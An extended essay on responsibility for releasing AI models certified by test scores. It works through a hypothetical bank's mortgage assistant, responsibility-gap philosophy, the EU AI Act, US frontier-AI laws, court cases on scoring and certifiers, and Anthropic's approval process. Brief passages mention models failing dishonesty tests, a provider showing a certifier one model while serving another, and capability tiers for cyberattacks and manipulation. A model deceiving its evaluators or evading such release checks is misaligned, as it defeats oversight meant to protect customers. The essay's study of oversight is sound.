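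The argument covers both moral blame and legal liability, but it is much weaker for liability. An insurer pays for accidents it neither controlled nor foresaw, and few people find that unjust. The argument also fits the mortgage assistant imperfectly, because the assistant doesn't rewrite itself between releases. But Matthias points out that people can't see what a neural network has learned by inspecting it and have to infer it by testing. The bank's engineers could not have predicted the reply to the couple, even though the model was no longer learning.

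Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that AI makes blame harder to assign, but argue that this "culpability gap" is only one of four. The second is a gap in moral accountability, which arises when people can't explain their own decisions, like a doctor who can't tell a patient what a diagnosis is based on. The third is a gap in public accountability, which arises when agencies hand decisions to IT experts and contractors whose work is hard for citizens to scrutinise. The last gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Engineers and managers may not see this as their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A fund that compensated every victim would not give them an explanation of the harm, and might make managers less careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the problem is not new, because bureaucracies caused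 harm with nobody to blame long before machine learning existed.

Other philosophers doubt that a culpability gap is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who note that people accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think people can accept such failures from machines too, if the machines reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and the tolerated failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this begs the question, since nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also object that "as low as technology allows" sounds like a matter for engineers. Experts may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect, while a well-informed outsider disagrees. For this reason, courts have been moving away from relying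 only on doctors' opinions to judge whether another doctor was negligent. The same objection applies to a bank that lets its engineers choose the 5.

### From the answer to the release

Suppose the bank now has an approver, a named person with the authority to accept the residual risk and release the model. Nobody at the bank chose the reply that misled the couple, but the approver chose to release the version, could have held it back, and knew that 12 of the 200 test replies had failed. So even if the gap argument is right about the reply, it doesn't follow that nobody controlled the release.

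Matthias comes close to conceding this in a note, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't warn of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the main one for certification. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make it directly, arguing that the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour.

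A release decision covers thousands of conversations, so an approver needs to know the failure rate. An approver who sees a failure rate of 6% can foresee many bad replies, though not which ones. In another note, Matthias argues that statistics don't help settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. This seems right about a single long wait for a lift, but not about a decision that covers so many cases.

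The approver might still plead ignorance. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. The excuse fails if an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they didn't foresee the specific one. Language models are known to overlook details, so a bank that never tested for omissions can't easily claim it had no way of predicting one.

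An automated gate doesn't remove the decision either. Someone chose to let the pipeline release versions without an approver, and could have chosen otherwise.

The gap argument is strongest where a model fails in a way that nobody had reason to test for. It also has some force when the approver weighed good evidence and the benefits justified the risk. Nobody is then to blame for the reply or the release, but the couple have lost their deposit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and morally acceptable. The bank may still owe the couple an explanation and their money back.

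### Many hands

Even when someone is to blame, it can be hard to say who. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, identified the same problem in computing, along with three other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss errors as inevitable bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

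At the bank, one person wrote the test questions and another wrote the rubric. Someone else picked the AI judge, a committee agreed on the weights, and a manager chose the 5. Each may have been only slightly careless, or not careless at all.

Thompson (2017) rejects a common excuse in organisations: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose that either of two managers can release a version by signing for it, and both sign. Neither signature was necessary, so each manager can point to the other, and if the excuse is valid for one, it is valid for both. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the other sufficient act. By this test, both managers caused the release. Describing the outcome precisely also helps, because it can be easy to say who decided not to compare the judge's grades with those of loan officers even if it may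 be impossible to say who caused the couple's loss.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, make the person at the top answer for everyone, treat each member as answerable for the whole, or judge people by their own contributions. Judging individual contributions is the fairest basis for punishment, but it requires an outsider to work out who did what. Courts often hold the organisation to account to avoid this work. Thompson objects that a forum that judges only the organisation blames or excuses all its members alike, regardless of how much each contributed.

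Thompson's remedy is to put named people in charge of the process, so that it is clear whom to blame if they leave a known defect in place. At the bank, someone's job would be to keep re-examining the judge, the weights and the threshold. These overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable, but Thompson admits that the two requirements conflict, because much of what an overseer needs to know comes from friendly colleagues inside the organisation.

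### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest to the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded to a stall by pulling the nose up instead of pushing it down. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish looks at how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though research has found that people handle sudden handovers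 badly. Under that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, which left only the crew to blame.

A certification for the mortgage assistant could have the same effect. If it states that the assistant is fit for use because a loan officer checks every estimate, any bad estimate that reaches a customer is by definition the officer's failure, no matter how many estimates the officer has to check.

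In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are always innocent, and writes that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. Operators also don't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and months of inquiries had taken place before the press reported it. Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents and the American news coverage of them, which shows that moral crumple zones occur but not how often. None of the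 cases involves someone who signs off test results.

An article on AIhub adds that the person in the crumple zone prevents most failures by correcting the AI's errors, and that the AI gets the credit. If loan officers quietly fix bad estimates, the assistant's record improves, and the bank may conclude that it needs fewer loan officers.

### Three hard cases

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) breaks accountability into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. At the mortgage bank, those who might be accountable are the designer who built the score, the manager who set the threshold, the approver, the bank and the vendor that supplies the AI judge. The answers below concern their moral obligations, and the law may impose others.

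The AI judge might pass replies that ignore leased cars because it doesn't count a lease as a debt. Loan officers might have compared its grades with their own on a large sample and still missed the error because nobody in the sample leased a car. The claim that nobody could have known would be doubtful, since car leases are common and a tester who listed ordinary household debts would have thought of them. Often, when people make this claim, nobody has looked for the error.

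But suppose nobody could have discovered the fault, perhaps because it appeared only with one rare phrase. Then nobody deserves blame, but all five still owe something. The designer owes the approver a corrected score and an account of how the team checked the judge. The manager who chose 5 should reconsider whether it left enough room for grading errors. The approver has to be able to tell the board, and any regulator that asks, what evidence they had when they accepted the risk. The bank owes the most to its customers. It should trace everyone who received such an estimate, including those who haven't complained, and warn them before they bid. There is also a good case for the bank compensating the couple even though it wasn't at fault, because it gained from automating the advice and they never agreed to carry the risk. As soon as the vendor learns of the fault, it has to tell the bank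 and the other companies that use the judge, which the bank has no way of reaching.

Not knowing about the fault is an excuse only until someone discovers it. After that, anyone who has the power to stop the assistant but leaves it running does so knowingly.

The case is different if a manager lowered the threshold a week before release. Suppose the bank also requires 97% of factual answers to be right. The new version gets 480 out of 500, or 96%, and the manager lowers the requirement to 95%. This might be justified if, for example, someone had copied the 97% from another product and the 20 errors are trivial. The 95% interval around the result runs from about 94.3% to 97.7%, so the result is consistent with a true accuracy of either 95% or 97%. The manager could cite this uncertainty to support the change, but it is an equally good reason to demand more evidence. It is better to judge the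 manager's reasons by whether they would have supported the same change before anyone had seen the score.

The manager owes the approver those reasons before the release, including the fact that the version had failed the old requirement. If the manager is also the approver, nobody inside the bank is in a position to question the change, and the bank ought to find someone who is. If asked, the designer should say plainly that the change allows up to five wrong answers in every hundred, where the bank had allowed three. An approver who saw only the word "pass" may have an excuse, but not if a routine question would have revealed the change. The bank's leaders can't claim surprise if they tied the manager's bonus to the launch date, because Thompson gives pressure to finish quickly as an example of what makes safety lapses foreseeable. The vendor probably owes nothing here, since its judge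 didn't grade the factual questions.

The couple's loss came from advice about debts, which the factual test doesn't measure. If that version would have passed the advice test anyway, the manager may be to blame for the change but not for the loss. The bank should still hold the manager to account, and look for another cause of the error in the estimate.

A reviewer examines the evidence behind a score before the approver decides. In the remaining case, the reviewer signed forty reports that day, which leaves 12 minutes for each if she worked eight hours. At five minutes each, she could read only two of the assistant's 200 replies in that time, so her signature can't mean that she checked them all.

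What she did wrong depends on what she signed. "I have seen the score" would have been true, but "I have examined the evidence" would have been false, and she owed the approver the truth. She may say that she had no choice. Thompson reads that excuse as a claim that every option was bad, so we need to ask what her options were. She might have been able to write "not read" on 35 of the reports, or to tell the approver that the workload was impossible. If she would have lost her job for doing either, she is less to blame, though probably not blameless.

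The approver knew, or could easily have found out, how many reports the reviewer handled, and so can't treat her signature as proof of a careful review. The designer owes her a report that puts the failed replies on the first page, so that she can make some use of her 12 minutes. If the manager chose a lenient threshold assuming that a person would catch the remaining errors, the manager had to check that she had time. A vendor that advertises its judge as letting one person certify forty models a day owes its buyers evidence that this works. The bank owes its customers a real review or an honest statement that there wasn't one. It also owes the reviewer enough time to read and the power to refuse. If it dismisses her after the couple complain but gives her successor forty reports a day, each report will still get only 12 minutes.

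## Whom the law holds answerable for a certified model

A court or regulator starts from the roles that the law defines, rather than from what the reviewer and the others morally owed. In the European Union, the AI Act puts most duties on the provider. The provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the mortgage bank operates in the EU, it is the provider of its assistant, even though it built the assistant on another company's language model. It is also the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. The Act defines no separate roles for the designer of the score, the manager who set the threshold or the approver.

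The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and judging creditworthiness. The mortgage assistant is a borderline case. It estimates what customers can afford from their income and debts, which is close to judging creditworthiness, but loan officers make the lending decisions, which suggests that the assistant only informs customers. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. An estimate based on someone's income and debts is probably profiling. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that a provider relying on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. The rest of this section assumes that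 the assistant is high-risk.

### Acceptable residual risk

The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the rule closest to the bank's gate. Before release, the provider has to test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider also has to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The 5 in the bank's code meets the requirement for a threshold set in advance, but the bank would have trouble meeting the article's other requirements.

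The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, but the weighted sum $R$ addresses only the overall risk. The assistant would still pass if three of the 100 attacks succeeded, but the bank would have to explain why that rate is acceptable in itself. Separate thresholds like Maiorano's fit the article's text better. The article also covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the bank's tests leave out. Discrimination in mortgage lending is both known and foreseeable, so a bank that never tested for it could hardly claim to have dealt with it.

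The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" doesn't identify who judges, and the article sets no numerical limit on risk. The provider answers for the judgement but can delegate it to an engineer, a committee or the chief executive. It could argue that a program comparing a risk score of 4.4 with a threshold of 5 applies a judgement that someone made earlier. That argument seems reasonable for a small edit to a prompt but much less convincing for a new model, because the person who chose the threshold knew nothing about that model's failures, and the article requires continuous risk management with regular reviews.

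The manager who lowered the accuracy requirement from 97% to 95% after seeing a result of 96% probably did so too late. The thresholds have to be "prior defined", and the natural reading is that the provider must define them before the test. On that reading, the version has failed, and the bank would have to test it again with fresh questions to use the new threshold. This protects customers less than it seems to, because a version that is really 94% accurate still has about a one in five chance of scoring at least 95% on 500 fresh questions, and the article sets no limit on the number of attempts.

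### Who assesses the system and who signs

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures that cover the AI system's whole life. The European Commission's *Article 17* says these must include test procedures and how often to run them, rules for handling modifications, and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The provider can choose who holds each responsibility. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a draft European standard for this article assigns responsibility to top management.

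A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met most of Article 17, including the accountability framework. It still has to meet the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. Anyone trying to identify the responsible person at the mortgage bank would therefore have to look mainly at banking rules.

Depending on the system, either the provider or a notified body must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before release. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the assessment routes, and a 2026 amendment revised the one for regulated products.

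| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied official EU standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards, or with only some of them applied | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and creditworthiness | The provider |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, which may be a notified body |

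The bank would assess its own assistant. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. None of these checks is a new test of the assistant, but they require the provider to examine the evidence and reach a conclusion, a step the bank's pipeline lacked. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the documentation to include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", so an unattended run that only writes a line to a log would not be enough.

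The provider then issues a declaration of conformity and, under the European Commission's *Article 47*, takes responsibility for the system meeting the Act's requirements. In the terms of *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, the declaration is an attestation by the maker. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*, it states that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", even when a notified body has assessed the system. It also gives the name and function of the person who signed, and on whose behalf they did so.

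The person who signs the declaration is the closest thing the AI Act has to a named approver, but they sign for the bank, and the Act's duties stay with the bank. If the declaration is false, the authorities can fine the bank up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National law and the signatory's employer determine whether the signatory faces any consequences.

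The declaration doesn't give the couple who lost their deposit a right to compensation either. The AI Act provides for fines, not damages, so they would have to rely on national contract, tort or consumer law. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products released after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses like theirs.

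ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it, typically for three years with a check each year. Dhiman argues that this certification is not interchangeable with legal conformity, because the standard covers an organisation's processes and the Act covers a particular system, so the mortgage bank could hold a valid ISO certificate even when its assistant ignored the car payments.

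The legal position of the AI judge's vendor is less clear. The Act requires a provider to have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools or services "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system", covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The judge is not part of the assistant, so the vendor could argue that this rule doesn't apply. But one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions that such suppliers help with testing and evaluation. The bank should want the agreement in any case, because without it the vendor may have no legal duty to disclose the judge's error rates or report a fault.

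### Whether Article 14 requires approval of each release

The European Commission's *Article 14*, headed "Human oversight", requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Its wording does not require a person to approve every release. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it), override an output and stop the system. At the mortgage bank, this would let a loan officer reject an estimate for one couple. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a result, but only in remote biometric identification, where they confirm each identification rather than the release of the system.

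The best argument for the wider reading is that the provider must identify oversight measures before release, so someone must have considered them by then. But the bank could meet this requirement by designing a stop button once and then letting its pipeline release every later version. Article 14 also does not protect the reviewer with forty reports, because a program that scores models is not on the list of high-risk uses.

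The article can still affect a release indirectly, because it allows a provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer, such as having staff check the system's answers. If the bank judges the residual risk acceptable because it relies on loan officers to catch bad estimates, that judgement depends on how many estimates they can check. If they can check too few, the certification could put them in Elish's moral crumple zone, where they would be blamed for errors they had little chance to catch.

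The duties that bear on release are therefore those in Articles 9, 17, 43 and 47. The Act requires people to examine and sign for a system, but not for each of its versions. After the first release, a provider needs a new conformity assessment only for a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the underlying language model would probably qualify. A bank that planned for weekly prompt edits, described them in its documentation and tested each one could probably release them through an automatic gate without a new declaration.

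### When the duties begin

None of these duties binds the bank yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as judging creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not name the part of the Act that contains Articles 43 and 47, but these articles cannot apply to any system until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

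A system already in service on the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A bank therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. How long this exemption would last is unclear. The regulation's operative text refers to "significant changes", while the explanatory recital describes systems whose design "remains unchanged". An assistant that gets new prompts and tools every week will not stay unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

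### General-purpose models

The company that supplies the bank's language model already has legal duties. Cooley notes that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

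The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a signatory to decide in advance how it will determine whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The signatory must define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin, but it chooses where one tier ends and the next begins. If it doesn't find the risks acceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model.

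The framework OpenAI published to comply with the Code is one example. For cyberattacks, a model reaches Tier 2 when it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Tier 3 when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Every six months, it will also consider whether to update the report on its most capable models, though it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

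These tiers are more informative than a single score, but the framework sets none for harmful manipulation, one of its four systemic risks, so there is no published threshold for a model to cross. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, which may be right.

The Code is more specific than Article 17 about responsibility. It separates overseeing the risks, which a board committee might do, from owning them, which falls to senior executives. It also requires someone to support and monitor risk management, such as a chief risk officer who doesn't run the core business, and someone to provide assurance, such as the head of internal audit. OpenAI's published framework names companies and a board, but no individual. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk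 there. The framework doesn't say whether those directors could stop a release the American parent wanted. But it is a public summary, so the version for the regulator may be more precise.

### Duties under American state law

American states have regulated frontier developers but not the mortgage bank. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

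These developers must publish a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they review both before a release. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and describes any role outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

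SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, but it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives legal force to thresholds that companies choose for themselves. If a framework states that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, as xAI's once did, releasing a model that fails the test may violate the law. The company can change the threshold, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. One drawback is that the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a firm number is easier to break than a promise to use "overall judgment".

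SB 53 requires no outside audit of compliance and makes no named person answerable. In OpenAI's case, the responsible party is a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC. The law protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. This might protect a reviewer at a frontier developer who had to sign forty reports a day and reported the problem, but only if the danger was catastrophic or the developer was breaking the law.

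New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the state legislature first passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

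Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The value of these audits will depend on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks a developer only against its own framework can find that the developer broke a commitment, but not that the commitment was too weak.

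These duties fall on companies, but American law can also make individuals answerable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. No state has imposed a similar duty on the person who approves a frontier model.

Congress might go further, but it had passed none of its major AI proposals by early December 2026. The AI policy publication Transformer compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the federal government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act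 would set no binding federal safety standards.

### When a score is already a decision

None of these laws settles whether the person who produces a score shares in the decision that someone else bases on it. The EU Court of Justice answered a similar question about credit scores in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

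The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Except in limited circumstances, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that producing the score was itself such a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it didn't know. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score.

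This reasoning carries over well to models in one respect, because it depends on how people use a score and not on their job titles. If an approver releases every version that scores below 5 and rejects the rest, whoever chose the score's weights has in effect made the decisions, and can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that someone else signed. The concern about explanations carries over too. If an outside vendor computes the score and keeps its method secret, the approver is in the lender's position and can't justify the result to anyone.

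The ruling doesn't legally apply to the approval of models. Article 22 gives rights to people who are the subject of a decision, not to models. Customers can't use it to demand that a human review a release either, because $R$ is a score of the assistant, not of them. The mortgage bank designed its own score and can explain it, so the gap that worried the court is also smaller there. The ruling doesn't shift all responsibility to whoever produced the score, since the lender still has to answer for refusing the loan.

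*SCHUFA* could apply directly to the assistant's affordability estimates. If loan officers drew strongly on them when deciding on loans, each estimate could count as an automated decision about a customer. In the couple's case, the officer disagreed with the estimate and turned them down, so the ruling wouldn't help them.

### When a certifier misses the fault

People harmed by a certified system may want to sue the outside body that certified it, particularly if the maker has no money left. In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. Schmitt had the implants removed and, because PIP was insolvent, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland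 had visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and had never inspected its business records or ordered tests of the implants.

In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided on 16 February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court agreed that certification exists to protect patients, but left the question of when a careless certifier must compensate them to national law.

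National courts then reached different results. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion. In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it neglects its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In October 2018 France's Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the certifier had been negligent and was liable to patients. A certifier can therefore be liable to people it has no contract with, but the outcome depends heavily on the country and on what the court thinks should have made the certifier suspicious.

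The parallel with AI is close where a notified body is involved. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system, much as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP. A provider could repeat PIP's deception by documenting one model and serving customers a cheaper one, and a certifier who read only the documents wouldn't notice. On the reasoning in *Schmitt*, a credible report that the model in use behaves differently from the certified one should oblige the certifier to investigate. The AI Act is stricter than the old implant rules in one respect, because a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself.

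Most high-risk AI, though, has no outside certifier to sue. The bank assesses its own assistant, so *Schmitt* gives the couple no second defendant. Even if there were one, the couple's loss was purely financial, and courts generally award damages more readily for bodily injury. The outside organisations that test frontier models report findings but don't certify that a model meets legal requirements. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 come closer to TÜV Rheinland's role. If one of them overlooks a fault, an American court may have to decide whether the auditor owed a duty to the people the model harmed.

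## Who approves a release inside an organisation

These laws put most of their duties on companies and leave each company to choose who may release a model. The mortgage bank could give that authority to an engineer, a committee or its chief executive. The sensible choice depends on what the approver has to do.

### Accepting the residual risk

Suppose the bank makes its head of retail lending the approver. An engineer gives her the score of 4.4, a reviewer tells her that the AI judge misses some bad replies, and the bank's lawyer advises waiting a month. All three inform her decision, but the new version reaches customers only if she releases it. By releasing it, she accepts the residual risk, knowing that 12 of the 200 test replies failed and that some customers will get bad advice.

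The engineer's result is wrong if somebody miscounted, the review is wrong if the reviewer missed a flaw, and the lawyer's advice is wrong if the reasoning was bad. The decision to accept the risk of harm can be wrong even if everyone else did their job correctly, because the benefits may not justify the harm or the person who accepted it may not have had the authority to do so.

An approver has authority over a release if it can't go ahead without her approval and her refusal stands. If the engineers can proceed without her, or can look for another manager to sign when she refuses, she is only an adviser, whatever her title. A security officer who can block a release but can't order one has a valuable veto, but someone else still has to accept the risk.

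The phrase "accepting a risk" is slightly misleading. A company that accepts the risk of a flood in its own warehouse will pay for the damage itself, but the head of lending accepts a risk that falls largely on other people, such as the couple who lost their deposit. That is a reason to give the job to someone senior enough to turn down a profitable launch, and to make sure she hears from the staff who handle complaints.

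An approver can also accept some risks in advance. She might let prompt edits go live automatically for the next three months, provided the underlying model stays the same and none of the three failure rates rises by more than one percentage point. The bank's existing rule that anything scoring below 5 may go live is also an advance acceptance, but it has no end date or named approver.

### Why the builder should not decide alone

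In accounting, separation of duties means that the employee who enters a payment may not also approve it. This makes fraud harder, because a thief needs an accomplice. It also catches honest mistakes, which is probably the greater benefit for AI models. An engineer who never thought of car payments while building the assistant is unlikely to think of them when deciding whether it is ready.

A second person helps only if she can catch faults the first person missed. If the builder misses 20% of serious faults, and a colleague who runs her own tests misses 30% of those, together they miss 6%. But if the colleague only reads the builder's test report, and the report doesn't mention car payments, she will miss any fault involving them.

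The same reasoning applies to whoever sets the threshold. A pass shows very little if a manager who needs the release can also change the threshold, as in the case where the accuracy requirement dropped from 97% to 95%. The manager may propose the threshold, but someone else should have to agree to it, preferably before the test.

The builder should still have a say because she knows the system best. It is useful to have her state in writing that she would release it, as long as someone else must also approve. But adding people may make each of them less careful, because they assume the others have looked, which is Thompson's problem of many hands again. A sensible compromise is to divide the testing and reviewing among several people and leave the acceptance to one named person. A start-up with three employees may not manage that, but it can set its thresholds beforehand and ask an outsider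 to try to break the model.

### Anthropic: two approvers and a board that hears afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people make biological weapons. The policy's main document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and outsiders usually also comment.

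The draft and this feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint some of its directors. Including the feedback is a good rule because it lets the directors see objections that the approvers set aside.

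A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models at a particular date, so approving a report is not the same as approving a release. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy describes how to approve a report in much more detail than how to approve a single model.

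The board and the trust must each approve a release when the case for it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the risk that a company's model adds to what other companies' models already create. The mortgage bank would be making this kind of argument if it said that its customers could get equally bad advice from a rival's assistant. The argument is sometimes sound, because withholding a thirteenth model protects hardly anyone if a dozen others already give an attacker the same help. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and together they may create a risk that none would have accepted alone.

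Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The company now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. The new policy allows for this argument, and the extra approval from the board is a check on it. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides when the argument plays a "major role". The officer, who is one of the two usual approvers, makes judgement calls on interpreting the policy and so may end up deciding whether the board has to approve.

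Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. A model crosses that threshold if, for instance, it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The trust can request a review in other cases and has to approve the choice of reviewers. It gained these powers in April 2026, according to the published version history (Anthropic, 2026).

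Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

Outside review can come late. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may appear five weeks after the chief executive and the officer approved it. Anthropic wants to move towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the trust complete theirs. Even then, the reviewers could not overrule the approvers, though their comments could embarrass them.

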